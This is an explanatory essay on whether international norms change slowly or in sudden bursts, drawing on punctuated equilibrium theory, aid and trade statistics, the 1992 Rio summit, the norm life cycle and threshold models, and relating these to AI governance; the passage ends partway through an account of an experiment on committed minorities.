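# Sudden change in international norms after long stability, and what it implies for AI governance

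## What is an international norm, and what counts as a sudden change?

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states, or other actors in world politics, ought to behave. For example, soldiers should spare the enemy's medics, and a government should not annex its neighbour. No world police force enforces these expectations, yet governments put real effort into meeting them or explaining why they have not. Some scholars of international relations hold that norms stay much the same for decades and then change a great deal within a few years. Others think most of the change is slow and looks abrupt only because a treaty has a single date. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who hopes for or fears binding international rules on artificial intelligence has to guess how such rules arrive, and most of the available evidence is historical.

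### Norms, treaties, custom and soft law

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Because norms concern what is appropriate, people who break one meet disapproval, and people who keep one earn praise or, once everyone takes the norm for granted, no reaction. A norm need not be good; norms also supported imperialism and the divine right of kings. Since nobody can observe an expectation directly, Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in how actors justify their behaviour. In the 1990s the United States kept explaining why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if it recognised no norm against them. Finnemore and Sikkink also define norms separately from behaviour so that they can ask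 whether norms affect it.

A treaty is narrower than a norm. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines it as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The first Geneva Convention, which protects wounded soldiers and the people who treat them, is an example. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes how a state joins a treaty. The state usually signs first. Where the treaty also requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to it, but it signals willingness to proceed and obliges the state not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, and the interval gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. The treaty enters into force when its own conditions are met, typically a fixed number of ratifications,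 and even then it binds only the states that have consented.

These steps can be years apart. The Vienna Convention itself dates from 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, which covers treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force in 1999, when the guide appeared.

Customary international law is unwritten law that arises when states behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, treats these as two separate things to prove in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), so habit alone is not enough. For example, states had long followed the rules on treaties as binding custom before diplomats wrote them down in 1969. The Commission requires "no particular duration" so long as the practice is widespread,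 representative and consistent. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by it. The conduct of companies and other private actors does not create custom.

Soft law covers declarations, principles and codes that are not legally binding. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to avoid creating obligations, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. But soft law can become binding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 began as a non-binding text, and its provisions later gained force as custom. A resolution cannot create custom by itself; states have to act on it and regard it as law. *Evolution of Selected International Norms Since the 19th Century*, a chart from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), notes that many norms since the 1990s rested on frameworks that did not always need ratification.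 Such norms may have no treaty date.

Scholars of norms use "institution" to mean a collection of norms and practices. Sovereignty is the standard example. Finnemore and Sikkink warn against treating it as one norm, because its parts have changed at different times. Their warning applies to any claim that sovereignty appeared or collapsed in a given year.

### Four dates for every norm

A norm therefore has no single start date. Four dates are worth recording for each case: when someone first proposed the norm, when it became a formal rule, when behaviour changed, and when people came to take it for granted. These may not occur in that order.

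Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025), in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, give two examples of formal rules and state behaviour not changing together. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, states that go to war ought to declare it. They have largely stopped doing so since the Second World War, but the formal rule has not changed. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 outlawed war, but states continued to fight wars. Bernstein and colleagues allow that the pact may still have contributed to later changes in how states justify them.

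Whether women's suffrage counts as a sudden change depends on which date is used. Finnemore and Sikkink begin with the Seneca Falls convention in the United States in 1848. Twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The rate rose tenfold, from one country every four years to more than two a year, so 1930 looks like a sharp break if the change is dated by when behaviour changed. Measured from the first proposal, the change took a century. The UN General Assembly did not adopt a formal international rule, the convention on women's political rights, until 1952, after most of these countries had already acted.

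The tenfold figure is open to some doubt. New Zealand was the first country to give women the vote, in 1893, and counting from then instead of from 1848 cuts the increase to between four- and fivefold. The number of states was also growing. Finnemore and Sikkink put twenty states at about a third of the total in 1930, which implies about sixty states altogether. Adding the forty-eight later adopters to those twenty gives sixty-eight, without counting Switzerland, which held out until 1971. Some of the later adopters must therefore have been new states rather than existing ones that changed their laws. These corrections have less effect on the evidence about why countries adopted women's suffrage. Before 1930 no country did so without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so with no such pressure at home. That is a sign of a norm cascade, the rapid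 spread of a norm once it has enough support.

### Sudden compared with what?

The idea that long stability broken by short bursts of change might be the normal pattern came from the study of fossils. In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), Eldredge and Gould argued against phyletic gradualism, the view that an entire population changes slowly and evenly into a new species. The fossil record mostly lacks the long runs of intermediate forms that such change should leave. Darwin attributed the gaps to an imperfect record, but Eldredge and Gould proposed that many of them are real. They argued that a new species arises quickly, in a small population isolated at the edge of the old range. Fossils from the old range would therefore show the ancestor more or less unchanged through many layers, and then abruptly its successor.

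Their complaint was partly about method. A gradualist who found a gap in the fossil record could always blame missing layers of rock, so no gap could count against gradualism. Historians of norms can make the same mistake in either direction. One who expects slow change can nearly always find a forerunner, such as a pamphlet or a failed resolution, and one who expects sudden change can date everything from the treaty. Fixing the four dates in advance partly guards against both mistakes.

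Political scientists took up the idea in the following decades. According to Wikisum's *Krasner*, an anonymous set of student notes, Stephen Krasner applied it to state institutions in 1984, arguing that a crisis produces institutions, which outlast the society they suited until another crisis removes them. The version that caught on came from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's 1993 book on American policy. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, 2018) illustrates it with German citizenship. A 1913 law survived the Weimar Republic, the Third Reich and the Bonn Republic with only modest adjustments until parliament replaced it in 1999, opening citizenship to children born in Germany whatever their parents' descent.

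Baumgartner and Jones kept the older theory of incrementalism, in which governments adjust existing policy at the margins, to describe stable periods, and added periods of sudden, large change. They borrowed this pattern from the biological theory but explained it by scarce political attention rather than isolated populations. Later versions also cite institutional friction, the costs and vetoes that stop an institution from adjusting as events unfold.

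According to Joly and Richter's *The calm before the storm* (2022), Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz brought the pattern of long stability and sudden change into international relations research in 2000, with a study of long military rivalries. Goertz extended it to norms in *International Norms and Decision Making* (2003), and Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg applied it to the agendas of international organisations in *Stability and change in international policy-making* (2017).

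Other fields often omit two conditions of the original theory when they borrow it. Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, recovers both from Gould's later writing and argues that the theory describes change without explaining it. First, the theory makes a claim about relative frequency, so abrupt change has to be the dominant pattern and a single case establishes very little. Second, a punctuation is short only relative to the stability that follows it, so change that looks extremely slow to someone watching living animals can look instantaneous in the fossil record.

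Whether a change counts as sudden therefore depends on the timescale. Fifty years is about 13 per cent of the time since 1648, the traditional starting date for sovereignty, but it is most of the time since researchers named the field of AI in 1956. A rule that took fifty years to spread could count as a punctuation in the history of the state and still be useless for governing a technology that changes every few months. Gould's condition also means that nobody can say yet whether a burst of rule-making in the 2020s was a punctuation, because too little time has passed to show whether a long period of stability will follow.

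Whether a norm seems to have changed also depends on who is observing it. Most outside observers of UN peacekeeping see large changes over the years, for instance in when troops may use force. Bernstein and colleagues point out that peacekeepers themselves often report continuity, above all in the norm of impartiality.

### Three descriptions to test

There are three competing descriptions of the historical cases. The first is steady change, in which norms shift a little at a time, roughly in step with events. The second is long stability followed by sudden change, in which very little changes for decades and then rules, behaviour and expectations all change at nearly the same time. The third is long preparation followed by sudden formal adoption, in which campaigners, lawyers and officials work on a norm for years with few visible results, and then governments quickly write it into a formal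 rule.

Statistics can help test whether change is steady. Joly and Richter describe the usual method, which is to take something countable, such as a budget, and plot how often each size of yearly change occurs. If governments responded in proportion to events, the plot would be a bell curve. A plot with a tall, thin peak and fat tails has more tiny changes, fewer medium-sized ones and more very large ones than a bell curve. Joly and Richter found this pattern in troop deployments, foreign aid and international trade. Norms can seldom be counted each year, however, so in a historical case the evidence for steady change would be a series of intermediate steps (partial rules, regional rules, exceptions that narrow decade by decade), with no short period accounting for most of the movement.

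The same plot does not distinguish long stability from long preparation, because it records what governments did, not the work that came before. The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought a burst of new measures on intelligence, aviation security and border control. Joly and Richter note that many of these had already been under discussion, and the attacks gave their supporters a chance to get them adopted. The change looks sudden on a chart of legislation but might barely show on a chart of proposals.

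We should therefore examine how much time passed between the first proposal and the formal rule, and what happened in that time. Early drafts whose wording reappears in the final treaty would be evidence of long preparation, as would a standing campaign or a few states that adopted the rule early. Long stability followed by sudden change would require stronger evidence that hardly anyone was pressing for the rule's content ten years before, and that behaviour and expectations changed at about the same time as the text. A lone pamphlet should not count as preparation, because somebody thought of almost every norm earlier and nearly every case would then qualify. Selection bias is also a problem, because failed campaigns leave fewer histories than successful ones. Even if every successful treaty had a long run-up, that would not show that run-ups produce treaties. Some cases will fit none of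 the three neatly. Suffrage had long preparation, but the sudden change was in what states did at home, and the international rule came later.

For AI, which of these descriptions is right affects what governments and campaigners should do now. If norms change steadily, the scarcity of binding international rules today is a fair guide to the next few years, and small improvements are the ones worth pursuing. If norms change in jumps, today's scarcity is a poor guide, and rules could follow quickly after a shock. If the jumps draw on earlier preparation, then definitions, draft texts and inspection methods need to exist before the shock, because there will be little time to develop them afterwards. The gaps between the four dates matter just as much. The Vienna Convention took eleven years to enter into force, which probably did limited harm because states already followed many of its rules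 as custom. Eleven years before 2026, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots did not yet exist. An AI treaty could count as sudden by its signing date and still take effect too late to affect the systems its drafters had in mind.

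## Why do international rules stay the same for so long and then change a lot at once?

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, trace both the long periods of stability and the bursts of change to the way governments divide their work. A government has thousands of matters to deal with, but its leaders can argue about only a few at a time. They leave the rest to specialists, the officials, legislators and interest groups who work on one subject for years, mostly out of public view.

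### From scarce attention to overcorrection

Specialists bargain with one another and make small adjustments to policy. Sometimes a single interest dominates a subject, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. A monopoly needs an institution in charge and a simple public image that most people approve of. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had both for as long as people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. While outsiders stay uninterested, the monopoly counteracts pressure for change. American institutions reinforce this effect because a proposal needs the consent of several separate bodies, so a campaign has to be large before it achieves anything.

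Policy stays nearly still while the world changes, so the mismatch between them grows. At some point people start to see the issue differently, as they did when opponents of nuclear power drew attention to its dangers and environmental damage. Politicians who used to leave the subject to specialists now want a say, and most of the newcomers favour change. Attention then attracts more attention, and a small change can grow into a large one.

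US crime policy in the late 1960s followed this course. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues think no one can say which of the three trends was the main cause, because each reinforced the others. After 1968 the trends stopped moving together, and the specialists regained control of the policy. Changes made in such a period tend to last, because reformers build them into new institutions that remain after the public has lost interest.

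Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, explain the size of these corrections by comparing them to earthquakes. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust together while pressure builds, and when they slip, they release the accumulated strain, not just the latest small push. Institutional friction, in the form of costs and vetoes, affects governments in the same way, so they do too little for years and then make up for it all at once.

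A shift in attention can also produce a large change without any accumulated strain. People tend to judge a complicated choice by one aspect at a time. Suppose a policy promotes economic growth but harms human rights. If people's attention moves from growth to rights, they may reverse their decision even though nobody cares more about rights than before. So an abrupt change in an international rule is not good evidence that moral beliefs changed abruptly.

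A large change does not need a large event. Grains of sand dropped steadily on a pile mostly cause small slides and occasionally a huge one, though every grain is the same size. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a 1995 finding by their co-author James True that domestic politics affected American defence spending more than the dissolution of the Soviet Union did. They also warn that major change requires attention but attention does not guarantee it, since reforms often fail when the time comes to decide.

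### Friction between states

In Stephen Krasner's earlier version of the theory, crises play a bigger role because only they remove outdated institutions. According to the reading notes in adambrown.info's *Approaches to the state*, he thought institutions last because they make dealings cheaper and give people shared expectations.

In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz counted 1,166 rivalries between pairs of states since 1816 and classed 63 of them, about 5 per cent, as enduring. In their model, a dispute escalates quickly and then either ends early or locks in. A locked-in rivalry can last for decades because neither side can resolve it, and then it ends quickly. Goertz and Diehl (1995) had already compared when enduring rivalries began and ended with when large political shocks occurred, such as world wars, civil wars, territorial changes and new states gaining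 independence. They concluded that shocks were a "modest necessary condition" for rivalries to begin or end. Rivalries seldom did either without a shock around the same time, though many shocks may not have started or ended any rivalry.

Joly and Richter explain why friction should be especially high between states. A few people at the top of the executive control foreign policy, so campaigners have fewer places to take their case than they would with schools or hospitals. Ministries follow established routines. Powerful states defend arrangements that benefit them, and many international bodies require consensus, unanimity or some form of majority. States are also more entangled than they used to be. Joly and Richter cite a count of international regimes that rose from 2,906 in 1981 to 4,916 in 2003. Changing a common rule therefore means overcoming resistance inside each country and then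 again between countries. But the same ties can speed up change once an important state or a large enough group of states has moved, because the others then have more to lose by staying out.

Explanations that rely on shocks can become circular. Manulak, in *Institutional Suboptimality in World Politics*, notes that scholars often treat a major institutional change as proof of a shock. By that standard, no major change could count as happening without one. Gordell and Volgy, in *Political shocks in foreign policy and international politics*, help avoid this problem by distinguishing potential shocks from actual ones. A fair test would choose wars, crashes and disasters by size alone, then count how many led to new rules.

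### Critical junctures and path dependence

A critical juncture is a period in which choices are unusually open and have lasting effects. Capoccia explains in *Critical Junctures* that economic conditions, organisations and prevailing ideas normally leave decision-makers few realistic options. During a juncture these constraints loosen but do not disappear. A juncture has to be short compared with the stability that follows it, and the longer it lasts, the more likely the constraints are to return before anyone has settled anything. Manulak cites recent work suggesting that junctures last longer in international affairs than in domestic politics.

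Path dependence makes the choice last. Once people have invested in an arrangement and organised their affairs around it, every alternative is harder to adopt than it was at the start. An option that was easy to choose in the first year may no longer be feasible after twenty years, even if most people would prefer it by then.

To show that a period was a critical juncture, a historian has to establish who made the decisions, which other options were really available, how close the decision-makers came to choosing one of them, and what would probably have followed if they had. A juncture can therefore end without any change. Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen call it a near miss when people propose a change, seriously consider it and narrowly reject it. Histories of international norms are biased towards successful campaigns, and studying near misses helps to correct this.

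This research also raises a problem for the earthquake analogy, in which pressure builds until something ruptures. People in Britain had demanded parliamentary reform since the mid-eighteenth century, and parliament passed the Reform Act in 1832. Capoccia reports Thomas Ertman's finding that the demand rose in hard times and fell during prosperity or national emergency. Ertman attributes the act to decisions by a few politicians between 1827 and 1835. Other historians see a continuous build-up, and scholars who stress prior conditions would say that the long-standing demand limited those politicians' choices. But if Ertman is right, political pressure can fall as well as build, so a long period without reform does not make reform more likely.

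### Measuring the pattern across countries

Joly and Richter carried out the most direct statistical test of the theory in foreign policy. They collected yearly figures for three things:

- the number of American troops in each foreign country from 1950 to 2015, and the deployments of 26 European states from 1995 to 2017;
- the aid that each of 23 rich countries gave to each recipient from 1995 to 2015, corrected for inflation;
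- the trade of the same 23 countries with each of their partners over the same years.

Joly and Richter turned these into yearly percentage changes and measured how far each set departed from a bell curve. For aid and trade they used L-kurtosis, which is higher when a set consists of many tiny changes and a few very large ones. To calculate it, they take four changes at random and subtract three times the gap between the middle two from the gap between the lowest and the highest. They average the result over all possible draws, then divide by twice the average gap between two changes taken at random. Changes spread evenly over a range score zero, and a bell curve scores about 0.123. The score approaches 1 when a few enormous changes outweigh everything else. They preferred L-kurtosis to the ordinary kurtosis statistic because extreme values distort it less.

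| Yearly change in | Years | Average L-kurtosis | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All development aid | 1995–2015 | 0.753 | Greece, 0.498 | United States, 0.979 |
| Trade | 1995–2015 | 0.523 | Japan, 0.282 | Norway, 0.887 |
| Programmed aid | 2000–2015 | 0.868 | France, 0.589 | Germany and the Netherlands, 1.000 |
| Humanitarian aid | 2000–2015 | 0.731 | Luxembourg, 0.520 | Denmark, 0.917 |

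Even the lowest score, for Japanese trade, is more than twice 0.123. Joly and Richter published graphs for troops but no L-kurtosis scores. The American graph has a tall peak and fat tails, which they connect with a large permanent presence abroad and occasional massive deployments to war zones. The European graph has a similar shape with a less prominent peak.

They attribute the differences between the averages to friction. Donors plan programmed aid several years ahead, so it passes through slow official procedures and should change either very little or a great deal. Humanitarian aid follows famines and floods more closely. Governments have the least control over trade, which depends on foreign demand and the world economy, so friction within governments should matter least there. The average scores fit this reasoning, and both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but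 there are many exceptions. Trade scores higher than aid in six of the 23 countries, including Canada and Norway. Humanitarian aid scores higher than programmed aid in six, including the United States, France and Japan. Finland and Greece are exceptions in both comparisons.

### What fat tails do not show

An aid programme that starts very small can grow by a very large percentage. One that goes from $1,000 to $1 million has risen by 99,900 per cent, and a few cases like that can dominate a country's score. The German and Dutch scores for programmed aid are 1.000, the highest possible, and look much more like the result of such cases than of friction. Joly and Richter removed zeros but kept small amounts, because any other cut-off would have been arbitrary, and they acknowledge that keeping them raises the scores. If small sums are more common in one kind of aid than in another, they could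 also explain part of the difference between the averages.

The fat tails themselves are probably real. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?* (Epp and Baumgartner, 2014) left out cases where the previous year's figure was below $50 million and still found an L-kurtosis of 0.62 for the US federal budget from 1947 to 2012. Dropping the nine most erratic budget categories lowered it only to 0.56.

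The evidence that friction causes the fat tails is weaker. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) derive fat tails from uneven attention alone, so friction is not the only possible cause. Aid and trade respond to different events, so Joly and Richter cannot rule out that the events account for the difference between them. A country's trade with a partner also adds up the decisions of many firms, which partly cancel out, and that alone would lower the trade score. The 2009 study by Baumgartner and colleagues isolated friction better. It compared institutions within the United States, Belgium and Denmark that all faced the same range of social problems, so differences between them had to come from the institutions. In each country, the institutions where decisions took more effort had the more extreme distributions.

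The comparison to a bell curve also assumes that the events governments respond to are themselves normally distributed. That is plausible when a study covers everything a government does, because thousands of unrelated trends average out. Baumgartner and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail for a single area, such as American defence policy, where a war can dominate the series. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* adds that the usual argument also requires the spread of events to stay constant over time. If some years are quiet and others turbulent, pooling them gives a tall peak and fat tails even if the government always responded in exact proportion to events.

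Shuffling the years would leave L-kurtosis unchanged, so it cannot be used to distinguish forty quiet years and a burst from large changes scattered throughout. Epp and Baumgartner used the original sequence to check whether large budget changes lasted. They treated the top and bottom tenth of yearly changes as punctuations. Between 17 and 54 per cent of these were soon reversed, depending on how strictly one defines a reversal. On their preferred definition, in which at least half of the change disappears within four years, 279 out of 726 were temporary. American spending on disaster relief jumps and falls back repeatedly, whereas spending on space flight rose steeply for the Moon programme and never returned to its earlier level, and only the second pattern resembles a change of norm.

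Joly and Richter's results make it unlikely that states generally adjust their foreign policies smoothly, which is some reason to expect rules to change unevenly too. But the results concern money and soldiers, so they are not direct evidence about how norms change. A government can double its aid without changing its view of what it owes to poorer countries, and an expectation can collapse while budgets stay the same.

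### The Rio Earth Summit of 1992

The UN Conference on Environment and Development, held in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, is an example of rapid change in international rules. Representatives of 178 countries attended, including more than 100 heads of state or government. Governments agreed to create a Commission on Sustainable Development and to strengthen an existing environmental fund. The process also led to three conventions, on climate change, biological diversity and desertification.

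Manulak argues that no outside shock explains the timing. Most of the problems had been developing for at least ten years, and the solutions that governments adopted had been prominent for at least five. Scientific understanding had changed little just before the 1992 conference. Governments met that year mainly because it was the twentieth anniversary of the first UN environment conference, in Stockholm.

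His explanation is that states find it hard to coordinate their effort. Before a government can negotiate seriously, it has to settle its own position, which takes up cabinet time and starts fights between ministries. It may then have to get a treaty ratified and pass new laws. This work is wasted unless most other governments do the same, so each waits for the others. A war or a crash gets governments to negotiate at the same time, but a slow trend does not. Canada, for example, spent decades trying to interest the US government in acid rain. A prominent date can also get governments to negotiate together, because each expects the others to prepare for it. Campaigners and researchers time their work for the same date, and the deadline gives negotiators a reason to make real offers.

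Manulak also reports that states concluded more than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties in two two-year bursts, one in the early 1970s and the other in the early 1990s. This clustering is better evidence for his point about coordination than for the importance of anniversaries. The 1972 Stockholm conference did not mark an anniversary, and its own tenth, thirtieth and fortieth anniversaries all fell outside the two bursts. He also mentions the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995, twenty-five years after it entered into force. But the treaty itself required a conference on its future that year, so the date was more than symbolic.

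It is also debatable whether Rio happened without a shock. Joly and Richter list the end of the Cold War among the events that changed many countries' foreign policies, and the Soviet Union had dissolved only six months before Rio. No environmental disaster determined when the conference took place, but the political change may have made agreement there easier.

Even with that reservation, Rio counts against the view that institutions change only in a crisis. It fits better with Baumgartner and Jones's account, which never required a large event. It does not fit the earthquake analogy, in which strain builds until it exceeds the friction and nobody can predict when. Accumulated problems gave governments something to agree on in 1992, but the timing of their agreement depended largely on the calendar. Anniversaries and scheduled conferences are known years ahead, so campaigns can prepare for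 them in a way they cannot for shocks.

Of the three descriptions of norm change, long preparation followed by sudden formal adoption fits Rio best. The main ideas were circulating by 1987, and states opened the climate and biodiversity conventions for signature in 1992. Nearly all countries later joined both. Behaviour changed much more slowly. Global carbon dioxide emissions were still rising three decades after governments signed the climate convention.

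## How does a new norm spread from a few states to most of them?

Governments have a reason to wait for one another before accepting a new norm, much as they did before Rio. A government that accepts a restriction early may bear the burden alone, but once nearly all the others have accepted, it has to explain any refusal. Its decision therefore depends partly on how many others have already accepted, so adoption can start slowly and then speed up sharply.

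### The norm life cycle

The best-known account is the norm life cycle that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed in 1998. It has three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. Different people drive each stage, with different motives and methods.

In the first stage, norm entrepreneurs (people or groups who campaign for a new norm) try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders not to treat captured medics as spoils of war. Entrepreneurs rename and dramatise a problem to make people see a familiar practice as wrong. Sometimes they break existing standards on purpose, as when suffragettes chained themselves to fences and went on hunger strike. Finnemore and Sikkink doubt that anyone can explain such sacrifices without empathy, altruism or belief in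 the cause.

Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build their own, while others work through bodies such as the United Nations or the World Bank, which have more leverage over poor states but also have other purposes. Many World Bank economists, for example, resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not put numbers on the costs and benefits. Most norms, though not women's suffrage, have had to become part of international rules or organisations before they could spread widely, since this settles what counts as a violation.

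In the second stage, the states that adopted the norm early press the rest to follow, with help from international organisations and campaign networks. Finnemore and Sikkink call this process socialisation, and it works through praise, criticism, sanctions and incentives. Governments give in because they want other states to see them as legitimate, partly because their own citizens judge them against governments abroad. They also want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. If this is right, governments that are unsure of their standing should adopt new norms most eagerly. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it was less secure about its role as a political leader.

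By the third stage, people follow the norm out of habit and no longer debate it, largely because of professional training. Lawyers, doctors, soldiers and economists learn what their profession considers proper and apply it when they work in ministries and international bodies.

Many norms never reach a tipping point. Temperance did not, although many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also organised a powerful campaign for it. Margaret Keck and Sikkink argue that campaigns cross cultures best when they concern legal equality, or bodily harm to vulnerable people with a short chain of causes between the act and the harm. Norms against smoking and drinking, for example, became stronger once people knew about second-hand smoke and fetal alcohol syndrome. Richard Price doubts that a norm's content determines whether it succeeds. He argues that chemical weapons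 are no more terrible than other weapons that states never singled out for prohibition.

### A third of states, including the critical ones

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest two conditions for tipping. The first is that a norm rarely tips before about a third of states have adopted it. Women's suffrage had reached that share by 1930. In May 1997, 60 states, also about a third, supported the ban on anti-personnel landmines, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

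The second condition is that critical states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, adopt it. A country that had never made or used landmines was not critical to banning them. Britain and France were critical because they produced mines, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped start the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Powerful states are not always critical, since the norm against landmines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

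Both conditions are easier to apply to the past than to the future. Finnemore and Sikkink call them tentative and acknowledge that scholars had found tipping points in the data without explaining why they occur or how to predict them. Researchers chose 1930 as the threshold for suffrage because they could see what happened afterwards. Anyone can likewise identify the critical states once a treaty has succeeded. To make a prediction, a researcher would have to name those states in advance and say what should happen if they refuse.

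### The threshold model

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, supplies part of the missing explanation. In his model, each person faces a yes-or-no decision and has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. He takes the thresholds as given and studies what happens when people with different thresholds watch one another.

His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot whatever the others do. The rest have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

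If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window. But nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Ninety-nine of the 100 people are the same in both crowds, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below x, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by time t. Then

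r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. In the first crowd, there is always one more person ready to join. In the second, the process stops at 1 per cent.

This result does not depend on evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2, although the average had not changed. He also imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. In just over half of these crowds, at most one person riots.

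If governments behave at all like this, one norm can spread while another with almost the same support fails. A campaign's failure is weak evidence that few governments were sympathetic, and a later success does not show that many changed their minds in between. The timing of a norm's spread is hard to predict because it depends on the few governments that would adopt it next, and an average of all governments' views gives no information about those few.

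The people in Granovetter's model follow their thresholds exactly, which makes his cascades unusually fragile. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people sometimes act too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent. They drew thresholds from the same bell curve at its critical spread. With exact thresholds, only about a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation. With small errors, the groups converged on full participation within about 25 rounds, because somebody eventually joined before their threshold was reached. Groups of ten remained unpredictable.

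So a norm with enough potential support may eventually get past a gap, and the world's nearly 200 states look more like the larger group. But if governments reconsider a question once a year, 25 rounds would take a generation. Where only a handful of states matter, the group of ten is the better comparison.

### When one state counts for more than the others

Granovetter also considered what happens when people give more weight to what their friends do. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting. Someone with a threshold of 50 per cent would stay out if he counted everyone equally. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and he counts each friend twice, his count is 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins.

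The same method can represent a great power. Suppose 80 ordinary states count for one point each and a great power counts for 20, for a total of 100. Forty of the ordinary states have thresholds from 0 to 39 points, the great power has a threshold of 40, and the other forty states have thresholds from 60 to 99. The first forty states adopt the norm one after another, which brings the total to 40. The great power then joins and raises it to 60, and the remaining states follow.

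If the great power refuses, the total stays at 40. Half of the ordinary states have adopted the norm, well over a third, but the next one will adopt it only if the total reaches 60, which never happens. No other state has changed its views, and further persuasion of the first forty would not help.

The refusal has this effect only because the later states need more prior adopters than there can be without the great power. If the 80 ordinary states had thresholds running from 0 to 79, all of them would adopt the norm whatever the great power did, which is closer to what happened with landmines. The effect of a great power's reluctance therefore depends on how many other governments are waiting for it. Governments are more likely to wait if the norm would put them at a disadvantage against a rival that ignored it.

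By contrast, a great power that joins at the start adds 20 points at once, which meets the threshold of every state at 20 or less, so a gap like the one that stopped Granovetter's second crowd would not stop the norm from spreading.

### Hidden preferences and random shocks

Governments' thresholds are hard to observe, partly because governments have reasons to conceal them. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) uses similar concealment by individuals to explain why revolutions surprise people. Citizens who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition seems weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person sees the others' apparent loyalty and concludes that resistance is hopeless. The government can then look unshakeable until a minor event makes the opposition seem slightly larger. A few people speak out, which encourages others, and support collapses. The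 revolutions in Eastern Europe later in 1989 surprised leaders, participants and observers.

Governments can also hide their views about a norm. A government that privately favours a ban may say nothing for fear of offending an ally, and its silence helps persuade other governments that the ban has no future. A government may also endorse a norm it privately dislikes because objecting would be embarrassing, so a norm with many signatures could lose support as abruptly as it gained it. Counting public statements is therefore a poor way to estimate how close a norm is to tipping.

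The economist Peyton Young's 1993 model produces long stability and fast change without hidden preferences or a campaign. People meet at random and do best when they make the same choice, like drivers deciding which side of the road to use. Each person looks at a sample of recent encounters and picks whatever would have worked best in them. Occasionally someone chooses at random. A single odd choice has no lasting effect, because the next person's sample still mostly shows the old convention. Rarely, enough odd choices occur close together to make the alternative the better option, and then nearly everyone changes within a few rounds.

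A simplified calculation shows how long the stable periods can last. Suppose each of ten actors has a 5 per cent chance of departing from the convention in any round, and the whole group switches if at least four depart at once. The group then switches about once in 1,000 rounds, or about once in 14,000 if the chance of departure is 2.5 per cent. Larger groups can take far longer, although Glenn Ellison showed, also in 1993, that change comes much faster when actors respond mainly to a few neighbours. A small cluster can then change first and the new convention can spread from there, as a regional norm might.

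In the simplified calculation, the chance of change is the same in every round, however long the old convention has lasted, so the earthquake analogy does not fit this model either. The calculation also treats departures as independent, but a war or a financial crash can make several governments depart from a norm together. That might take centuries if each government departed independently by chance.

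### Experiments on committed minorities

Centola, Becker and colleagues adapted Young's choice rule to predict how large a determined minority has to be to overturn a convention (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). They tested the prediction on 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30.

In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Both people proposed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. They saw only their own choices and their partners', and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates, who made up 15 to 35 per cent of the group and always proposed the same alternative name.

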